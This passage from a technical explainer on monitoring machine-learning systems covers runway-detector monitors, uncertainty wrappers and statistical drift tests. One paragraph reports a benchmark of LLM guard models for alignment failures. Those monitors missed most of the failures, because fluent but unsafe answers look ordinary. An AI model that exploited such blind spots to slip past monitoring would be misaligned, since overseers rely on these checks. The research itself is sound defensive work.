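| Conditions and internal values | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
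| Input and internal values | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors. But they also rejected 31.1% of all images even though the detector had handled them correctly, and only 48.7% of the images were both handled correctly and accepted.

The result looks even weaker to a pilot who sees only accepted answers. The monitors accepted 59.2% of the images, and 17.7% of the answers for those images were wrong, compared with 20.2% of all answers without monitors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught errors on 8.2% of all images, while the monitors caught errors on 9.7%.

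The three monitors contributed unequally to this small advantage. The detector was wrong on 22% of the images that the operating-conditions monitor rejected and 21% of those that the input monitor rejected, hardly more than its overall error rate. It was wrong on 38% of those that the monitor of internal values rejected. The monitors' combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. Dario and colleagues emphasise this as evidence that the monitors complement one another, but three monitors that rejected images at random would show much the same pattern.

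The measure is slightly unfair to the first monitor, which rejects images from positions in which nobody should use the system. It penalizes the monitor for each of these rejections where the system's answer was correct. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability of the monitored system is too low for safety-critical use.

### Noise, fog and frosted blur

In a second experiment, the team altered the test images with five kinds of distortion at three levels of severity. The distortions did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so the monitor of operating conditions could not detect them. The table shows some results for the other two monitors, as shares of all images.

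| Distortion | Wrong without monitors | Input monitor: wrong and accepted | Input monitor: correct but rejected | Internal monitor: wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, small | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 28.0% |
| Gaussian noise, large | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% |
| Brightness, medium | 45.1% | 0.5% | 53.7% | 32.3% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 20.4% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% |

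Gaussian noise changes each pixel by a random amount. The input monitor rejected virtually every noisy image, which stopped all the errors but effectively shut the system down. At the lowest noise level, the rejected images included the 68% that the detector still handled correctly.

With medium frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, the monitor missed 85% of the errors. It rejected about 19% of the blurred images, the same share as of the undistorted ones, probably because this blur distorts shapes without changing the four averages much, whereas noise strongly changes the amount of edges and the variety of pixel values. A monitor of this kind can detect only changes in the properties it measures.

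The internal monitor performed worst where the detector did. Under heavy noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the monitor missed nearly all of these errors. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the detector, because a distortion that disrupts the detector also disrupts the values the monitor uses. There may also be a simpler reason. The boxes describe detected objects, so if the detector finds no runway, the monitor may have nothing to compare with the boxes.

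Rejecting most distorted images can make the system unavailable for long periods, although the detector would often still work. A faulty camera produces noise in every image until someone repairs it, and fog can cover an airport for hours. The team considers a high rejection rate acceptable because distorted images are rare. That would be reasonable if light noise affected one image in a thousand at random, since rejecting all of them would then reduce availability by less than 0.1 percentage points.

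### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

The results reflect the difference, described earlier, between a model's training distribution and its scope. Guérin and colleagues argue that, because of this difference, even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would sometimes be wrong about whether the model had made an error.

They tested this by simulating a monitor that rejected every unusual image and no others. They could do this because they had mixed ordinary test images with images they had made or chosen to be unusual, so they knew which were which. They ran the test with 27 sets of unusual images and two model designs.

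The simulated monitor did best when the unusual images showed objects outside the model's list of classes. The model can't be right about such an image, so rejecting it is always justified. Yet in more than half of these cases the monitor missed over 7% of the errors, because the model also made mistakes on ordinary images. With altered images, the monitor tended to miss more errors and rejected many correct answers.

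The brightened pictures described earlier show both problems. Given 10,000 originals and 10,000 pictures at a brightness factor of three, a detector that flagged every brightened picture and no originals would catch 4,480 errors. It would also miss the 630 errors on the originals and reject 5,520 correct answers.

Tests that use unusual inputs can also favour the wrong monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including ones based on the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, and found that the ranking depended on whether they had to find unusual images or the model's errors. Tests on the ImageNet-ES photographs led to a similar conclusion. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Corso, Karamadian and colleagues evaluated more than 500 models and found that skill at detecting unusual inputs was largely independent of accuracy, robustness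 and calibration, so a developer can't use a good result on one of these as evidence for the others.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard. The standard also affects how developers should build a monitor. In experiments by Guérin's team, a classifier misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Developers usually include such images among the monitor's examples of normal inputs. When the team removed them before fitting a box monitor, the share of errors the monitor caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

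Dario and colleagues, a group that includes three of the four people who made that argument, still defend input checks as a precaution. An input check does not depend on the model, so it can work when a distortion has disabled a check of the model's internal values. They would use the input check first, to remove clearly abnormal images, and leave the finer decisions to the internal check.

If a model was tested only in daylight, a correct answer at night may be luck, and the test results don't show how often the model will be right at night. Rejecting a night image keeps the model within the conditions it was tested in, even if its answer for that image is correct.

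That defence justifies using input checks, but it does not justify treating their detection rate as a measure of safety. If a developer reports that a monitor recognises 99% of unusual inputs, an assessor still needs to know how many of the model's errors it stops, on both ordinary and unusual inputs. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend including unusual inputs in tests of error detection, which researchers rarely do.

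### The uncertainty wrapper

A monitor can estimate how likely the model's answer is to be wrong, instead of accepting or rejecting each input. Kläs and Sembach, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, proposed an "uncertainty wrapper" that does this while treating the model as a black box. It distinguishes three sources of uncertainty: the model's general limitations, the quality of the current input, and the possibility that someone is using the model outside its intended scope.

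Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, give an example with a model that recognises German traffic signs. The model reports a speed limit of 50 in three cases, and only the wrapper's other sensors distinguish them. The wrapper puts the uncertainty at up to 100% when the satellite position is in New York, up to 0.2% when the car is in Germany in dry weather, and up to 1.7% when it is in the same place but rain is falling at 7 millimetres per hour.

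Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, explain how developers build it:

1. They choose factors that could affect input quality, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and ways to measure them.
2. A decision tree divides the intended scope into groups of situations with similar error rates, such as "dry and less than 15 metres away".
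3. They count the model's errors in each group, using representative data that played no part in building the tree.
4. They replace each observed error rate with an upper limit at a chosen level of confidence.
5. A separate part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the current input is out of scope, for example from the position.

Using the upper limit reduces the risk of underestimating the error rate in groups with little data. If the model makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, the observed rate is 1% and the upper limit at 99% confidence is about 2%. With 1 error in 100 cases, the observed rate is the same but the upper limit is about 6.5%.

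The wrapper then combines the two estimates. Let q be the probability of a wrong answer for an input that is within scope, and s the probability that the input is out of scope. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, by Kläs and others, derives this limit:

probability of a wrong answer ≤ q(1 − s) + s

With q = 2% and s = 10%, this gives 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.10 = 0.118, or 11.8%. The rule is algebraically identical to the formula for two independent risks, 1 − (1 − q)(1 − s), but it doesn't require independence. It follows from the definition of q, which applies only to inputs within scope, and from the assumption that the model gets every out-of-scope input wrong.

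That assumption is deliberately pessimistic. If the model got half of the out-of-scope inputs right, the figure would be 0.018 + 0.05 = 6.8%. But testing can't justify an assumption like one half, because there are infinitely many inputs outside the scope and no way to sample them representatively. Under the pessimistic assumption, even a model that made no errors within its scope would leave an uncertainty of 10%, so the most room for improvement is in the out-of-scope inputs.

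The same paper applies the rule to a car that must not overlook stop signs in Germany more than 0.2% of the time. If 0.05% of uses are out of scope, the error rate within scope can be no higher than 0.15%. Checking the car's position by satellite can raise this limit slightly. If half of the out-of-scope uses occur because the car has left Germany, and the check detects 99% of those, the permitted error rate rises to about 0.175%.

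A developer cannot claim the same credit for a statistical OOD detector. The developer can measure how often it raises false alarms on in-scope data, but not what share of all possible out-of-scope inputs it would catch. Kläs and his co-authors recommend such detectors as a last line of defence and consider it questionable to quantify their benefit in a safety argument. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos et al., 2023) proposes a graded scope score that a wrapper could use, but the score compares batches of inputs rather than single ones.

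The wrapper's decision tree creates abrupt boundaries, so the estimate can jump when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away. Gerber and colleagues tested five ways to smooth the boundaries. All five worked, but they made the estimates slower to calculate and harder to interpret.

Successive images of the same object can also share a cause of error, such as mud on a sign. Treating their errors as independent would give three images with an uncertainty of 10% each a combined uncertainty of 0.1%, which is too low. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) instead learn from data how much to trust a series, using features such as its length and how often the model's answers agree.

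The scope estimate has also had less testing than the quality estimate. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built wrappers for models that classify blood cells, but left out the scope estimate because all the samples came from the intended use. Their results therefore provide evidence about input quality but don't show whether a wrapper would detect a sample from the wrong kind of patient.

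A more recent method updates the error rates during operation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and keep a separate record of successes and failures for each. Separate records can reveal a dangerous situation that an average would hide. If a detector fails 1% of the time in clear weather and 20% in heavy rain, and heavy rain makes up 5% of its use, its overall failure rate is just under 2%.

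The method also records the uncertainty about each situation. With two possible outcomes, safe and unsafe, the usual setting gives an uncertainty of 2/(n + 2) after n observations, which is 20% after 8 observations and 0.1% after 1,998. When the current situation is uncertain, the system divides each new observation among the possible situations according to their probability. The method assumes that the failure rate within a situation stays roughly constant, so a new camera or a software update would make the old records misleading.

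### Detectors for large models

Researchers first developed most of these methods for models that choose from a fixed list of answers. A large language model has no such list, and its training text is so varied that it is hard to define what falls outside it. Detection is easier when the model serves a narrow purpose. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which Meta's LLaMA language models detected out-of-distribution text without extra training, and did better after further training on the intended kind of text.

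Another method in the survey compares the probability that a model assigns to a text before and after such training. When a banking assistant is trained on banking questions, a question about an overdraft becomes more probable, while a question about frogs probably does not. The comparison cancels out the effect of features, such as rare words, that make a text improbable both before and after training.

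Models trained on huge datasets can still make more errors on unusual inputs. *OODBench* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images and text, fell from 86.7% on ordinary images to 74.9% on one set of out-of-distribution images and 58.9% on a harder set. Newer models may do better, but the drop shows why a detector of unusual inputs could still be useful for a model trained on far more images than any runway-detection model.

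Developers can also use the detectors to look for errors directly. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts them to find hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) in a language model's answers to reasoning tasks. The adapted detectors worked well without additional training and needed only one answer per question, whereas some other methods compare several answers.

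The most direct evidence about monitoring comes from Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They tested guard models, which are classifiers that look for unsafe behaviour in a language model's conversations, on kinds of failure that the guards' developers had not foreseen. They then added two detectors of unusual text. One used the Mahalanobis distance, and the other used perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text of n tokens (words or parts of words):

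perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)]

If a model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Strange wording or an unexpected turn in the conversation raises perplexity.

Adding the detectors increased the share of failures caught from 39% to 45%, a bigger improvement than the team got from a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. The detectors are therefore worth adding, but the combined monitor still missed 55% of the failures. A fluent, ordinary-looking answer can be unsafe, just as the runway detector can be wrong about a clear picture. A measure of unusual text has little chance of catching such an answer.

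## Detecting change across a stream of inputs

Comparing groups of inputs can reveal a slight change in all of them that checks on single inputs might miss. Suppose the brightness of photographs sent to the skin app follows a bell curve, and a phone update raises it by 0.3 standard deviations. A quantile test with cut-offs of 1% at each end rejected 2% of photographs before the update and rejects about 2.6% after it, an increase that nobody is likely to notice. But the average brightness of 200 photographs taken after the update would typically exceed that of 200 earlier ones by three standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap that large about once in 370 comparisons.

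### Windows, features and alarm levels

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, studied monitors that compare one set of inputs with another. A monitor of this kind works in four steps:

1. The assessor chooses a reference window, such as the photographs from the developer's final test, and a recent window, such as the last 200 photographs.
2. Software reduces each input to a few numbers, called features.
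3. A two-sample test compares the features in the two windows. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both windows came from the same distribution.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%.

The features can be simple properties, such as brightness, or the model's own output scores. They can also come from an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the image. The test can't detect a change that doesn't affect the features. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that such changes are very rare unless someone designs them, but the frosted blur in the runway experiment suggests that they are more common than that when the features are simple.

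### The largest gap between two curves

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one feature at a time. Let F_ref(z) be the share of reference inputs whose feature is at most z, and F_new(z) the same share in the recent window. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

If 40% of the reference patients but 55% of the recent ones are under 35, D is at least 0.15. The test can detect changes in the average, the spread or the shape of a distribution, and the data need not follow a bell curve. With n inputs in each window, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds approximately

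1.358 × √(2/n)

The table applies this to patients' ages, assuming they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years. The third column gives the change in average age that corresponds to each value of D.

| Inputs per window | D must exceed | Change in average age | Time to fill the window at 20 photographs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.136 | 5 years | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 2.3 years | 50 days |
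| 5,000 | 0.027 | 1 year | 250 days |

A small clinic would need most of a year to detect a one-year change in average age, but a popular app might collect 5,000 photographs in an hour. Testing that many at once would raise alarms about changes that are real but too small to matter. A low p-value means that chance is a poor explanation for the difference, and with large enough windows this can be true of a tiny difference. The assessor can limit the window size, or require both a significant result and a D above some minimum, such as 0.1. A sensible minimum depends on how much change the model can tolerate, which the assessor can't determine from the input data alone.

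Because the KS test checks each feature separately, it misses changes in how the features relate to one another. Suppose two features usually rise and fall together, and a new camera makes them independent. If each feature keeps its old bell curve, the monitor is no more likely to raise an alarm than before.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is

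k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

This is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared MMD combines three averages:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If nothing has changed, old and new inputs are about as similar to each other as inputs within each set are, so the terms roughly cancel. If the average similarity is 0.50 within the old set, 0.52 within the new set and 0.45 between the sets, the result is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.12.

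To find out whether 0.12 is unusually large, the monitor can use a permutation test. It pools the inputs from both windows, shuffles them, deals them into two new sets of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD. It does this N times and counts the number of shuffles, b, that give an MMD at least as large as the original. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), which applies the test to bacterial genes, calculates the p-value as

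p = (b + 1) / (N + 1)

If 12 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the original value, p is 13/1,000, or 1.3%.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains why this controls false alarms even in small samples. If both windows come from the same distribution and the inputs are independent, every order of the pooled inputs is equally probable, so the original division is no more likely than a shuffled one to show a large difference. Several photographs of the same mole are not independent. They usually arrive together and fall into one window, but shuffling separates them, which makes the original windows look more different than they should. The monitor can avoid this by keeping each patient's photographs together when it shuffles.

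MMD can detect the broken relationship between two features that the KS test misses, but it needs far more computation because it compares every pair of inputs. Two windows of 5,000 inputs each contain about 50 million pairs. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) presents a version that is hundreds of times faster but loses a factor of about √2 in power (the ability to detect a real change). Kernel tests also lose power as the number of features grows, so it still helps to reduce each input to a short list of features first.

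### A classifier that separates old inputs from new

The assessor can also train a classifier to tell the two windows apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label the old inputs 0 and the new ones 1, shuffle them, train the classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed and the windows are equally large, the classifier does no better than chance, so its accuracy on n held-out inputs averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). At the 5% level, the alarm threshold is 55.8% accuracy for 200 held-out inputs and 50.8% for 10,000.

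If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, then by Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula the test detects the change about 41% of the time with 200 held-out inputs and 94% of the time with 1,000. But holding out more inputs leaves fewer for training, and a poorly trained classifier may miss the difference.

The classifier's advantage is that people can look at the inputs it most confidently labels as new. Rabanser and colleagues found that the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, differed significantly, although both should have come from the same source. Many of the most distinctive test images were sixes. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while the sixes in the test set were more open and centred. The difference did not harm the digit classifier's accuracy.

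A classifier can also rely on an irrelevant difference. If the skin app started saving photographs with a thin white border, the classifier could separate old from new perfectly by the border alone. The test would then raise an alarm every time, and a more important change in the moles could go unnoticed.

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on two collections of small images, which they altered in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating the images or removing one class. The table shows the share of changes each method detected at the 5% level for different numbers of recent inputs.

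| Method | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's output scores | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier separating old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

These averages combine easy and hard cases. With 100 inputs, the KS tests detected 82% of the large changes but only 14% of the small ones. Their good result is useful in practice because they run on output scores, which a deployed classifier already calculates. But the experiment used simple images and artificial changes, so the ranking may not hold for medical photographs. It also provides little evidence about long streams, in which neighbouring inputs often resemble one another, a problem the team left to later work.

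### Many features and many weeks

A monitor that tests 64 independent features at the 5% level raises at least one false alarm in most rounds, even if nothing has changed:

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96

When 64 features are each tested at the 0.05 level and none has changed, about three per round appear significant on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the alarm level by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value below 0.05/64, or about 0.0008. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the round to at most 5%, even if the features depend on one another.

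The correction makes real changes harder to detect. With 200 inputs per window, the KS statistic must exceed about 0.198 instead of 0.136. The correction can also leave a permutation test unable to detect any change, without anyone noticing. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.0008. The assessor would need about 1,300 shuffles or more.

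Repeating the test over time causes the same problem. If a monitor holds the false-alarm rate to 5% each week and the weekly results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. A Bonferroni correction for repeated tests requires the assessor to fix the number of tests in advance, but a monitor usually runs for as long as the system does.

### CUSUM

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method from industrial quality control that adds up small deviations as they arrive. Let x_t be the latest measurement, and μ and σ the average and standard deviation in the reference window. Starting from zero, the monitor calculates

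S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (x_t − μ)/σ − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. The constant k is an allowance for ordinary variation. While the process is stable, subtracting k keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. If the average rises by one standard deviation and k is 0.5, the sum gains about 0.5 per measurement. A second sum, with the sign of the deviation reversed, detects falls.

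According to SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, k = 0.5 and h = 4.77 give an average of about 370 measurements before a false alarm. The median is only 255, so half of the false alarms occur well before that average. After a rise of one standard deviation, the alarm takes about ten measurements to trigger.

An app that receives 1,000 photographs a day would get almost three false alarms daily if it applied these settings to each photograph. If it applied them to one average per day, it would get about one false alarm a year. The assessor should then calculate σ from the observed variation between daily averages, because weekends and holidays can make these vary more than the random differences between photographs would suggest.

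CUSUM is well suited to detecting a lasting change of roughly known size, and k is usually set to half that size. It is slow to detect much smaller changes. If the average rises by 0.3 standard deviations and k is 0.5, the sum still falls by 0.2 per step on average until it reaches the floor at zero. A CUSUM of averages also isn't designed to detect a change in spread alone, or in how two features relate.

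Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used a version of the CUSUM that adjusts for differences between patients. They ran two commercial AI systems on past chest X-rays from two NHS trusts. For each possible finding, a simple model estimated the probability p that the AI would report it, given the patient's age and sex. The CUSUM then accumulated evidence that the odds of a report had doubled or halved. In the standard formula for doubled odds, each X-ray adds log[2/(1 + p)] if the AI reports the finding and subtracts log(1 + p) if it does not. With p = 10%, a report adds 0.60 and no report subtracts 0.10. An unusually old group of patients therefore need not cause an alarm, because the model already predicts more findings in older people.

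The team used 5,000 simulations to set each chart's limit so that the chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm. Most findings were stable across the 898 X-rays at the first trust, but four charts raised an alarm. The team did not correct for the number of charts and acknowledges that some alarms may be due to chance. Forty charts, for example, would produce two false alarms on average. The team has no such results for the second trust because the platform deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the team extracted them.

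### Betting against an unchanged stream

A conformal test martingale lets an assessor check the evidence after every input without the risk of a false alarm growing towards certainty. The method gives each input a strangeness score, such as its distance from the most similar earlier inputs. The input's conformal p-value is roughly the share of scores so far that are at least as high as its own. If the inputs are independent and nothing has changed, each new score is equally likely to take any rank among the scores so far, so the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

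The monitor then bets imaginary money that the p-values will be uneven. In one simple strategy, it starts with one unit and multiplies its money by 1.5 − p after each input. A strange input with p = 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4, and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average factor is 1, so the monitor can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality, a result from probability theory, limits how often it can get lucky:

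P(the money ever reaches c times the starting amount) ≤ 1/c

If the alarm is set to go off when the money reaches 100 units, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the monitor's entire life, however often someone checks it. If a change made every p-value 0.1, the money would pass 100 units after 14 inputs.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two of these monitors together. One uses only the inputs, while the other uses the model's errors and therefore needs the correct answers. When the input monitor detects a change, the error monitor starts reweighting the older data to resemble the new data, which lets it tolerate a mild covariate shift. If the error monitor raises an alarm while the input monitor detects nothing, the likely cause is a concept shift.

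In one test, the team gradually altered the brightness of a stream of small photographs. When the change was slight and more than half of the images were unaltered, an ordinary martingale raised an alarm but WATCH did not. With the strongest change and only 30% of the images unaltered, WATCH also raised an alarm. On three other datasets, WATCH detected concept shifts after an average of 116 to 190 cases, versus 537 to 803 for an earlier sequential test with the same 1% limit on false alarms. The team later corrected a theorem that had omitted an assumption, but the correction did not affect the experiments.

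Those delays count only cases whose correct answers are already available, so the skin app's error monitor would also have to wait for biopsy results.

Martingales can also react slowly to a change that comes late. While nothing changes, the 1.5 − p strategy typically loses more than 4% of its money per input, leaving about a hundredth of a unit after 100 inputs. The monitor must recover this loss before its money can reach 100. WATCH reduces the loss by spreading its bets and leaving some money out of play. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the detection delay of standard martingales can still grow in proportion to the time before the change.

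Their solution is to start a new bet at every input, using a small share of the initial money. A bet that starts near the change has no old losses to recover. For a change after T inputs, the delay is then approximately

log T / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new distribution differs from the old. If a bell curve moves by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2, so halving the change quadruples the delay. After 10,000 unchanged inputs, the formula gives about 13 inputs for a change of 1.2 standard deviations and 205 for a change of 0.3. It holds only for very long streams, so real delays may be longer. In a simulation with the larger change, the new method was about 350 times as fast as a standard martingale for the latest change tested.

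The same paper shows that an assessor has to choose between limiting the probability that a monitor ever raises a false alarm and limiting how often false alarms occur on average. The second limit is weaker, because a false alarm is certain to occur eventually if the average time to one is finite, but it usually allows faster detection. In Prinster and colleagues' experiments, switching to it cut WATCH's average delay on one dataset from 190 cases to 156. The weaker limit is acceptable if an alarm only prompts someone to look at a chart, while the stricter one makes more sense if every alarm takes a hospital's system out of service.

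### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on a large natural change. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a model that detects 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They built three drift detectors. The first used an autoencoder to compress each X-ray into 512 numbers, the second used the model's 14 output probabilities, and the third used both. All three compared windows using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and a permutation test.

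For the COVID-19 experiment, the team repeatedly compared 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one. Each period normally lasted 30 days, with a 30-day gap between them, partly to keep the same patients from appearing in both. The team lengthened the periods when too few people came for X-rays early in the pandemic. The combined detector raised an alarm after COVID-19 arrived and again after the first wave ended, both times with some delay.

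The team made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so a single p-value below 5% would be weak evidence. The alarms are more convincing because they coincide with the pandemic, but they don't show what the detector responded to. X-rays with signs of COVID-19 became common just as many patients with other illnesses stayed away.

The model's average area under the curve (AUC) across the 14 findings remained nearly constant throughout. The model may still have worked well, but a steady average can also hide problems. As with Google's mammography system, AUC can stay the same when scores move relative to a threshold. None of the 14 findings was COVID-19, so the average did not measure whether the model recognised the new disease. The "correct" answers came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and that software could have become less accurate. When the team changed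 the mix of hospital sites in a separate experiment, the average measures moved by less than 3%, but results for individual findings were more sensitive.

Further experiments showed that detecting a change depends on the number of images in each window. The team replaced a growing share of the recent window with X-rays of men. With 4,000 images per window, the p-value fell below 5% once the replaced share reached 40%. With 500 images, it never fell below 10%. A small hospital may need months to collect 4,000 images, so it has to choose between checking often and detecting moderate changes.

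Detection also depended on the kind of patient. With 4,000 images, the combined detector detected the change when the team replaced 5% of the window with patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed 30% for patients aged 65 and over. Rarity alone does not explain this difference. Only 6% of the patients were in the younger group, but the detectors were also better at detecting extra inpatients, who made up 57% of the patients, than extra outpatients, who made up 19%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern. An assessor should test a detector separately for each group, because a detector that works for young patients may miss a change among older ones.

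### Fixed and moving reference windows

A rolling comparison like the one in the COVID-19 experiment can detect the end of a wave as well as its start. Once the pandemic has lasted several months, both windows contain pandemic patients, and the difference between them shrinks. When the wave ends, the windows differ again. A monitor that compared every month with data from 2019 might instead raise an alarm throughout the wave.

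A fixed reference suits an assessor who wants to know whether the system still receives the kind of data its developers tested it on. But it can raise an alarm every summer, when people send more photographs of tanned skin, unless the reference covers all seasons. Even then, July can look unusual compared with the average for the whole year. Comparing July with the previous July avoids this, but requires at least a year of records.

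A moving reference adapts to the seasons but can miss slow changes. Suppose the average age of the app's users rises by 0.1 years a week, and the monitor compares 5,000 photographs from each week with 5,000 from the week before. With the same bell curve as before, the true KS gap is always about 0.003, far below the alarm threshold of 0.027. After a year, the average age has risen by more than five years, and the monitor has raised no alarms except false ones. With a fixed reference, the gap would reach the threshold after about ten weeks.

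A reference that keeps growing has a similar weakness. Standard conformal martingales compare each input with the entire history, including inputs that arrived after a change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that if a change comes early and the stream continues, the inputs from before the change become a negligible part of that history. The history then consists almost entirely of inputs from the new distribution, and a monitor that has not yet raised an alarm may never do so.

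An assessor can use a fixed reference to detect slow changes and a moving one to detect sudden jumps, and count both when correcting for multiple tests. The length of the recent window also affects detection. If a change occurs halfway through the window, the KS gap is only half its full size. A shorter window fills with data from after the change sooner, but it can detect only larger changes.

Whatever window is chosen, detecting meaningful change requires knowing what is normal for the particular system. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) report that two-sample tests raise too many alarms without this knowledge. Companies often keep what they know about seasonal patterns in chat threads, outdated documents or individual engineers' heads. The review gives the example of a shopping site where visits from younger users suddenly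 drop. The cause could be the site's own advertising to older customers, a competitor's sale or a fault in the data pipeline, and the alarm looks the same in each case.

The cause of a change also determines whether the assessor should update the reference. If a brief advertising campaign caused it, the old reference will soon fit again. If the users have changed permanently, the assessor needs a new reference, but should first test the model on the new users. Otherwise the update will stop the alarm before anyone has checked whether the model still works.

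## Telling harmful changes from harmless ones without labels

A drift alarm shows that a system's inputs have changed, but not that its answers have become worse. An assessor who suspends the system after every alarm will often do so unnecessarily, and may still miss serious failures that trigger no alarm. Comparing the system's answers with the correct ones, which researchers call labels, would show whether they have become worse, but labels are often delayed or never available.

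*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties of a change. A change is detectable if a statistical test on the monitored data can pick it up, relevant if it alters the model's outputs, and harmful if it worsens a chosen measure of performance.

### A classifier that ignores one feature

A toy model shows how these properties come apart. Suppose a classifier describes each mole with two numbers, x₁ for the irregularity of its border and x₂ for its darkness. It calculates the score

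s = 1 · x₁ + 0 · x₂

and answers "malignant" if s is above 0. In the test data, the two features are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. A mole is malignant exactly when x₁ is above 0, so the classifier is always right.

| Change | Monitor of the inputs | Monitor of the scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ rises by 1 for every mole | Alarm | No alarm | 100% |
| x₁ rises by 1 for every mole | Alarm | Alarm | 100% |
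| Malignancy comes to depend on x₂ instead of x₁ | No alarm | No alarm | 50% |

If a phone update makes every mole look darker, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on x₂ with 200 photographs in each window will almost certainly raise an alarm, even though x₂ has a weight of zero and every score stays the same. If borders become more irregular, the classifier classifies 84% of moles as malignant instead of 50%. This change is relevant because it affects the classifier's output, but harmless because every classification is still correct.

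In the last row, pathologists adopt a definition of malignancy based on darkness, and the classifier is now right only half the time. The inputs and scores have exactly the same distribution as before, so no test on them can detect the change, however many photographs it uses.

### The same photographs, two accuracies

Even when the inputs do change, it may not be possible to work out the accuracy from that change alone. In the first section's invented example, a covariate shift raised the share of moles with irregular borders from 18% to 59%, and accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. A label shift that made about 61% of moles malignant could produce the same 59%, but accuracy would still be 90%.

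The photographs are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the photographs and the model's outputs must give the same estimate for both. That estimate will be wrong in at least one case.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine accuracy on the new data only if assumptions about the change leave a single possible P(y | x). More data of either kind cannot replace those assumptions. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), extra unlabelled inputs describe the new inputs more precisely but cannot show how labels depend on them.

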